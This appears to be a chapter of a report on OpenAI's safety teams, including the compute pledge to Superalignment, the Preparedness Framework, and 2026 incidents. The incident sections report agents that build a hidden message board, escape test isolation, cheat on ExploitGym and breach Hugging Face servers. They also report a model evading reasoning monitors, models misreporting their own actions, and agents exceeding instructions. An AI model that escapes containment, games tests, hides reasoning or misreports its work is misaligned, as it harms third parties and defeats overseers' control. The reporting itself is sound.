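Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that the team received far less than 20% through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. They said researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between those reviews, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

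One source said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Some may have resented the refusals. But they all agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, and Leike had complained publicly about compute a few days before Kahn's article. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

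OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a small allocation in the first year did not by itself break its promise. The team lasted ten months of a four-year pledge, and its plan called for vast amounts of compute only once the automated researcher existed. This defence would have been much stronger if OpenAI had given the team a schedule, since researchers can hardly design an experiment around chips that may or may not arrive in three years. It also doesn't explain why executives kept refusing smaller requests.

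In the summer of 2024, five senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would continue to uphold it over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The next day, in a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

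In July 2023, OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, whereas Altman's version covers any safety work. His version also leaves out "secured to date", so read literally it promises much more compute for a much vaguer purpose. If OpenAI may count all safety work against a fifth of its July 2023 compute, it has very likely met the pledge by now because it has grown so much, but that would not have helped the Superalignment team, which had already closed.

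### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

The team had lost one of its leaders long before it closed. In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team after November 2023.

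Five of the sources said the trouble over compute got worse after the board fight, while another said the team had it from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. If the trouble got worse after the fight, the team suffered because its protector had lost a power struggle. A shortage from the beginning would be worse for OpenAI's credibility, because it would mean the company promised a fifth of its compute without ever budgeting for it.

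Leike resigned in the same week that Sutskever's departure became public. On Friday, May 17, 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* and many other outlets reported. He added that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike was not a neutral witness, because he was a manager who had lost a fight over resources. But he made a specific complaint under his own name, when departing employees who criticized OpenAI could still lose their vested shares under its exit agreements.

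Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's wider research, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team. Leike had ended his posts by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change the company needed. Many other safety researchers also left, and by late August Fortune (2024) had named eight of them, including the cofounder John Schulman.

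### The team's research and the case for closing it

The team did real research with the compute it had. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023, with Collin Burns as lead author. People cannot yet practise supervising a superintelligent system, so the researchers had a weak model stand in for the human and a strong model for the superintelligence. They used a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 to label a set of tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones.

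GPT-4 consistently did better than its GPT-2-level teacher, which it could not have done by simply imitating it. When the researchers also rewarded it for sticking to its own confident answers where the teacher disagreed, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was short of what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct labels, and the method worked much less well for training a model to judge ChatGPT's answers. The experiments did not test whether the weaker model could restrain a stronger one that was trying to deceive it, so "teach" would be more accurate than Kahn's description of getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

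That same month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, set up a $10 million fund for outside research on superintelligence alignment. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and fellowships to graduate students. The money was useful to a small field, and OpenAI could give it away more easily than chips, which its product teams also wanted.

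The paper and the fund show that Superalignment did real work, but not that it had enough compute. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though outsiders cannot assess experiments the team did not run.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by arguing that safety research should put much more effort into testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less into theories about how to make future ones safe. They said this required, among other things, "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took their argument seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team may struggle to get chips and to persuade others to use its results. Researchers who work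 alongside the people training the next model can test ideas on it directly, but they may find it harder to spend a year on a problem that model does not have.

### Alignment research at OpenAI since 2024

Some of OpenAI's later research supports the case for integration. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), by Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, describes the company's main method for checking whether its alignment training has worked. OpenAI's newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company monitors this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. It tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models have less incentive to hide anything there. The method grew out of the same research that made the models more capable, and Pachocki argues that concrete progress on alignment has generally come this way.

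He also warns that the method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing that reasoning down.

OpenAI's engineers have used monitoring to catch real problems. In 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. A team concerned only with distant superintelligence might not have worked closely enough with that model to help.

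Safety work now uses a good deal of compute. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The similarity to the 2023 figure is coincidental, since this is the running cost of a safeguard and not a research budget. Neither that post nor Pachocki's essay gives the share of compute that alignment research receives.

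OpenAI has also continued to fund outside research. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute and worth more than £27 million in total. OpenAI said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires "significant compute", while outsiders can explore ideas that need less of it. This division of labour is sensible, and it is also a good reason for OpenAI to have given the Superalignment team the computing power it promised.

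Over the next few years, Pachocki plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which is close to what Sutskever and Leike proposed in 2023. He now believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team more than three years before its four-year deadline, which is still seven months away.

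### Prestige without a budget

Few safety teams have had as much prestige as Superalignment. One of its leaders had cofounded the company, and OpenAI had publicly described its work as vital to the future of humanity. But this prestige didn't entitle the team to any computing power. Executives outside the team decided each quarter how much it got, and they could refuse its requests without explaining why publicly.

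According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He kept his scientific reputation after the board fight but lost his influence over the budget, so for its last six months the team had a co-leader who could no longer help it get compute.

OpenAI may have fully intended in July 2023 to provide the compute, and Leike evidently believed that it would. But the pledge helped the company immediately, because the announcement was also meant to recruit leading machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, while OpenAI could delay providing the compute for up to four years. By the time the team needed the chips, OpenAI also needed them for products, and it had never set a quarterly amount that the team could hold it to.

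## OpenAI's Preparedness team and its successive heads

Unlike Superalignment, OpenAI's Preparedness team had a published procedure linking its work to release decisions. The team tested new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, requires OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing a model if the test results are sufficiently alarming, and in the worst cases before developing the model any further. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024), a spokesperson said the team helped evaluate the AGI readiness of OpenAI's models.

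Three people have led the team, none of them for a full year. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies.

### From a test result to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still in use in the summer of 2026. It covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

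Each area has two thresholds. A "High" model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. A model can also meet each threshold through another ability. For example, it is Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

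Suppose OpenAI has a new model that seems good at hacking. Staff first decide what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold, then run automated tests using the best available tools. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find a way around refusals. They report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as attempts by outside experts. A high score alone is not decisive, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were.

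If the model is rated High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI will do about each, and the evidence that these measures work. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

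The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may decide without consulting the group, which has no power under the framework to "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them.

The head of Preparedness has no vote at any of these stages, and the framework's appendix on who decides does not mention the post. The leadership could appoint the head to the Safety Advisory Group, but the job does not come with a seat. In the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI had the Preparedness team do the technical work and report regularly to the group. The head, the general counsel and several others can propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company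 complies with Californian and European law. The legal department runs that process.

This leaves the head with influence over the evidence, through the choice of tests and the reports that decision-makers read. That influence matters a good deal when someone keeps a record, and OpenAI has promised to document the reports and the group's reasoning. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If an executive overruled a clear warning, there would therefore be a record of it, though mostly inside the company.

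### The April 2025 revision

The first framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The April 2025 version drops the Low and Medium levels and permits the release of a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, objected that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were, even when no rule depended on them.

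OpenAI's old method of judging safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on the protected model, had a defect. A model trained to refuse would do badly on those tests but could still be dangerous to release if one clever prompt restored its abilities. Asking for evidence about each safeguard is more demanding in that respect, so the change is not simply a relaxation. But the new test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

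The revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers because OpenAI judged that it did not meet the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, partly because people outside classified programmes cannot study them fully.

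The most contentious addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

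There is a case for this clause when a dangerous ability is already freely available, since strict limits on one company's model may then inconvenience its users and protect nobody. The announcement requirement also helps, because it stops OpenAI from quietly lowering its standards. But OpenAI would judge all the conditions itself, and being "more protective" than a rival with no safeguards requires very little. For the holder of a readiness post, the clause means that a competitor's carelessness can weaken a requirement the team thought it had secured.

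OpenAI also had not yet specified safeguards for models rated Critical, the top level of the scale, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### Three heads and a long vacancy

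| Head | In post | Length | Why the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | About 9 months | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 to spring 2025 | 8 or 9 months | He returned to hands-on technical work, on healthcare |
| Vacant | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | About 10 months | OpenAI hired Scandinaro |
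| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 6 months | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

Madry's departure from the post looks the least voluntary. CNBC reported, citing sources familiar with the situation, that OpenAI had removed him (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, carried by NBC Connecticut). Altman said Madry was working on a "very important" research project, and a spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in research. Both accounts may be accurate, and a promotion for Madry could still have hurt the team, especially since it was less than a year old.

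Quiñonero Candela seems to have stepped down by choice. He wrote that management roles had kept him away from technical work since 2009 and that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, and that OpenAI had recently consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

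OpenAI kept the procedure running while the post was vacant. It published the revised framework in April 2025 and in June described the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. So OpenAI could do at least some of the work without a head of Preparedness. A case that the post is essential would need evidence of work that went undone in those ten months, and there is none in the public record.

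OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties as developing threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. Applicants needed experience in fields such as security, risk analysis or large technical systems. The advertised pay attracted more attention than the duties. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) and SiliconANGLE gave the base salary as $550,000, while *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang) put the top of the range at $555,000. OpenAI also offered shares. Altman warned that the job would be "stressful".

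A salary of that size suggests that OpenAI wanted a strong candidate in a market where such people are expensive, but it isn't evidence of the role's authority. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends when a model needs more safeguards and the leadership can reject that recommendation, so the word "determining" overstates the role's power to decide.

On February 3, 2026, Altman announced that Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, would become head of Preparedness, and called him "by far the best candidate". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Scandinaro as saying there was a lot to do and not much time to do it, and he held the job for less than six months.

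### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test without the safeguards it applies to public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, with some help from the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

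The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first step to May 12, when an agent (a copy of a model working through a task by itself) left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the program that supplied software packages to OpenAI's isolated test machines. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used Artifactory to post messages to each other, and by May 26 one had also used it to reach the internet.

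An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, when it observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for that repair did not know about the message board. Agents had rebuilt the board by July 8.

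Over the next few days, agents looking for answers to the test combined leaked Hugging Face passwords with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had found it.

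Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. By then, agents were also breaking into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

The Preparedness Framework depends on tests like this one, which OpenAI ran to find out what safeguards its models would need. OpenAI's account does not name the team that ran it, so blaming Scandinaro's team would be guesswork. But the framework itself had a weakness here, because it concentrates on deployment. It requires safeguards against a High cyber model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether testing a research prototype counts. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training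 runs, but not in these evaluations. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's new rules specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This power is much narrower than advising on catastrophic risk, but it is easier to use because responders don't have to be sure there is a problem before they stop a run, whereas on June 27 uncertainty had led to the run continuing.

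### Did OpenAI disband the team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July, within days of announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson on August 18: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

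The two accounts agree that senior staff are taking responsibility for separate subjects, and neither describes OpenAI as abandoning the work. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. It reported that Scandinaro was staying to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and OpenAI did not dispute this in its reply.

The dispute is over whether those subject leaders still form a team, which is partly a question of what "team" means. But catastrophic risk used to be one manager's whole job, and the subject leaders now report to the head of safety, who has other responsibilities. In its statement, OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness or explain what held the team together apart from a common boss. On the evidence from August, it is safer to say that OpenAI divided the team's work than that it abolished the team.

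OpenAI's motives are also uncertain. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quoted Brockman promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining, ahead of an expected stock market listing, and the two aims are compatible. A single unnamed source told the Financial Times of a "bubbling sense of anxiety" about a lack of focus.

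### One team or several

A central risk team can become the place where warnings "go to be filed", as TNW put it. Its members assess systems that other people build, and the builders can treat safety as somebody else's job. A cybersecurity specialist who works beside the engineers can get a network setting changed the same day. Most of the urgent work after the Hugging Face attack was of this kind: isolating machines, removing unnecessary access and extending monitoring to more runs. Biology and hacking also require different experts, who may gain little from sharing a manager.

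The argument for a single team is that some dangers span several subjects. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work independently for a long time. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The July incident came close to this. Agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A specialist who looked only at hacking scores, or only at how agents communicate in training, might have missed how the two combined.

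A single team also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. If three specialists each find their own part of the risk acceptable, a regulator may struggle to find out who judged the overall risk.

The incident is weaker evidence for both sides than it first appears. The late May warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and a team with an overall view should prevent that sort of failure. But OpenAI already had such a team in Preparedness, with a full-time head since February. The Safety Advisory Group could also take an overall view, since it reviews all three subjects before a release.

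Someone probably still needs to be responsible for the wider view, because the Safety Advisory Group works from reports that others bring to it. Subject teams could do the testing well if one person also had the duty to look for combinations of risks and the authority to demand data from every team. OpenAI may have given Jain that duty, but its August statement mentioned only the reporting line.

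### The Critical rating

OpenAI soon had a chance to show whether the function had survived the reorganisation. On August 7, about a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools.

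OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time OpenAI had placed any model at that level. The automated tests had become too easy to show Astra's limits, since it scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

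OpenAI made this assessment itself. The benchmark scores show what Astra can do with the special access OpenAI grants for defensive security work, not how the public version behaves.

The evidence on containment also comes from OpenAI. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first and added monitoring that can stop a task automatically.

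These figures warrant caution. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a correction warning that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Both findings fit Pachocki's warning about this kind of monitoring, which is one of the main new safeguards.

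OpenAI's compliance with its own rule is harder to judge. The framework required a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, but other training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI declared in a single post that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

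OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it made the rating official, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and on August 7 it could not. OpenAI also did not make the promised update in time. On August 18, it was still planning to revise the Preparedness Framework, so it decided what a Critical model required while it had one in development.

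Still, OpenAI found the danger, announced it before release and accepted delays to an important product. A Preparedness team exists to produce these results, but they came after the team had lost its leader. Comparison with the old arrangement is difficult because the specialists and the framework were the same as in July, and the company was under unusual pressure. State attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's had sent a subpoena. OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to slow down in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision came from the former Preparedness staff, the security team or executives alarmed by the summer's events.

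## OpenAI's safety staff and board committee in autumn 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets safety staff test models, report results and recommend safeguards. Whether they can stop a model depends largely on who hears their warnings, and OpenAI changed who hears them in July 2026. By early October, it had also halted training twice, cancelled a model weeks before its launch and dismissed three safety researchers. The employee who wrote the safety reports for twelve of its launches had resigned by then.

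### Safety under a research vice president

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered alignment and the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, Stan relayed a Wired report that he was leaving (*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan wrote that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

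News of the merger came out ten days before OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the merger was not a response to the attack. But the merger meant OpenAI was changing its safety leadership during its worst safety incident. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, according to Axios.

A reporting line determines who sets a team's priorities and who hears its bad news first. Suppose a tester finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model lies about its work. If the safety chief and the research chief have equal rank, the safety chief can take this to the chief executive, who is responsible for both and can hear them argue it out. If one vice president runs both teams, she can weigh the warning against the research schedule herself, and the chief executive may never learn of the disagreement.

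The arrangement also lets a leader in charge of both teams order changes to training, which is usually where a fault like lying has to be fixed. A separate safety chief would have to ask for them. So the merger probably helps with problems that researchers also want to fix, and does most harm when acting on a warning would set their work back by months. Staff can still get test results to the leadership through the Safety Advisory Group.

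Jain's interim title may have weakened her position, since an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who decide who gets it. By late September, the Wall Street Journal was calling her head of safety systems, without the "interim".

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's safety from such reports, and because he wrote them, he was well placed to judge how much care went into them. But under the Preparedness Framework, writing a report did not give him a vote on the launch.

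In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next with too little time for care. He objected to companies' habit of assuming they can fix problems as they appear. That is tolerable for a chatbot's bad answer, which somebody can report and an engineer can correct, but an agent acting by itself may do the damage before anyone notices. Robinson treated the Hugging Face attack as typical of the industry, and asked readers to imagine agents behaving like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock hospitals out of their computers.

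He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI's own account of the summer supports his view, since a second, independent check might have caught the mistakes its staff made before the Hugging Face attack.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because engineers can predict most of the ways reactors fail, and a reactor does not search for a way around its backup systems as AI agents did in July. Robinson seems to have seen this problem, because he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents and thought regulations and new laws would not be enough.

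OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson could still be right if launches are speeding up faster than those practices improve. He went further in a radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, saying that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Outsiders can hardly test a claim about culture, but they can look for signs of haste in the published reports, such as the late correction to the one on GPT-6 Astra.

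### The dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Many others repeated the story, including *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Journal later named the three, citing anonymous sources.

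OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). In a statement also quoted there, OpenAI said its investigation had found that they mishandled information "outside established company procedures", which broke the trust its work depended on. The quotations refer to both how the researchers obtained information and what they did with it. They don't mention a safety organisation, a detail that comes from the Journal.

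OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it. By October 3, Bot Mutiny had found no statement from the researchers, so only the company's account was public.

The company may have had good grounds. Its safety staff know about unpatched flaws in its systems and about models that can exploit them, and even a well-meaning recipient could let such details leak. Or the researchers may have been trying to warn outsiders about a danger that their managers had played down. Whistleblower protection would depend partly on what they shared and with whom, and neither is public.

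OpenAI had done something similar in 2024, when it fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever.

The 2026 dismissals, justified or not, probably made the remaining staff more careful about talking to outside safety groups. OpenAI gives such groups access, but it chooses them and sets the terms. An employee who thinks those terms hide something important now has a clear example of how going around them can lead to dismissal. The dismissals came within days of Robinson's essay and of a cancelled product launch, but the timing alone is no reason to connect these events.

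### A cancelled model and two halts in training

OpenAI stopped three things between July and October.

| What OpenAI stopped | Problem | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest planned run |
| Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet | September 25 to October 1 |
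| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty about its own actions, and acting without permission | Permanent |

The cancelled release is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop something. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

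Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

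The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for certain dangerous abilities, and neither fault is one of them, so the decision seems to have rested more on judgement than on a written limit. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the first model to fail that requirement. It is unclear who made the final decision.

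Some people suspect that companies use safety to explain away disappointing models. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quoted internet users who thought the first training halt might be marketing, or a template that other laboratories could use to excuse a poor training run. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety halt from an excuse. But Zeff reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was covering for a weak model.

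But stopping this model was easier than stopping some others would be. Paying customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the safety researchers and sales staff had much the same reason to reject it. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, and it still released others from the same generation. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and also lists a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra dated October 26. A harder test would be a model that customers want and only the safety team wants to hold back.

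Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation but objected that, without mandatory standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing" (lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions.

The first training halt applied only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman said the delay would affect later releases and that he still expected a new model soon, and GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. At the time he also told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI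 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but it gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to 刘's article, so even $15 million is about five hours' revenue. The delay may have cost far more, because investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

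The second halt began on September 25. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites that summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

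OpenAI gave a different cause a month later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. While training was halted, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1 without internet access.

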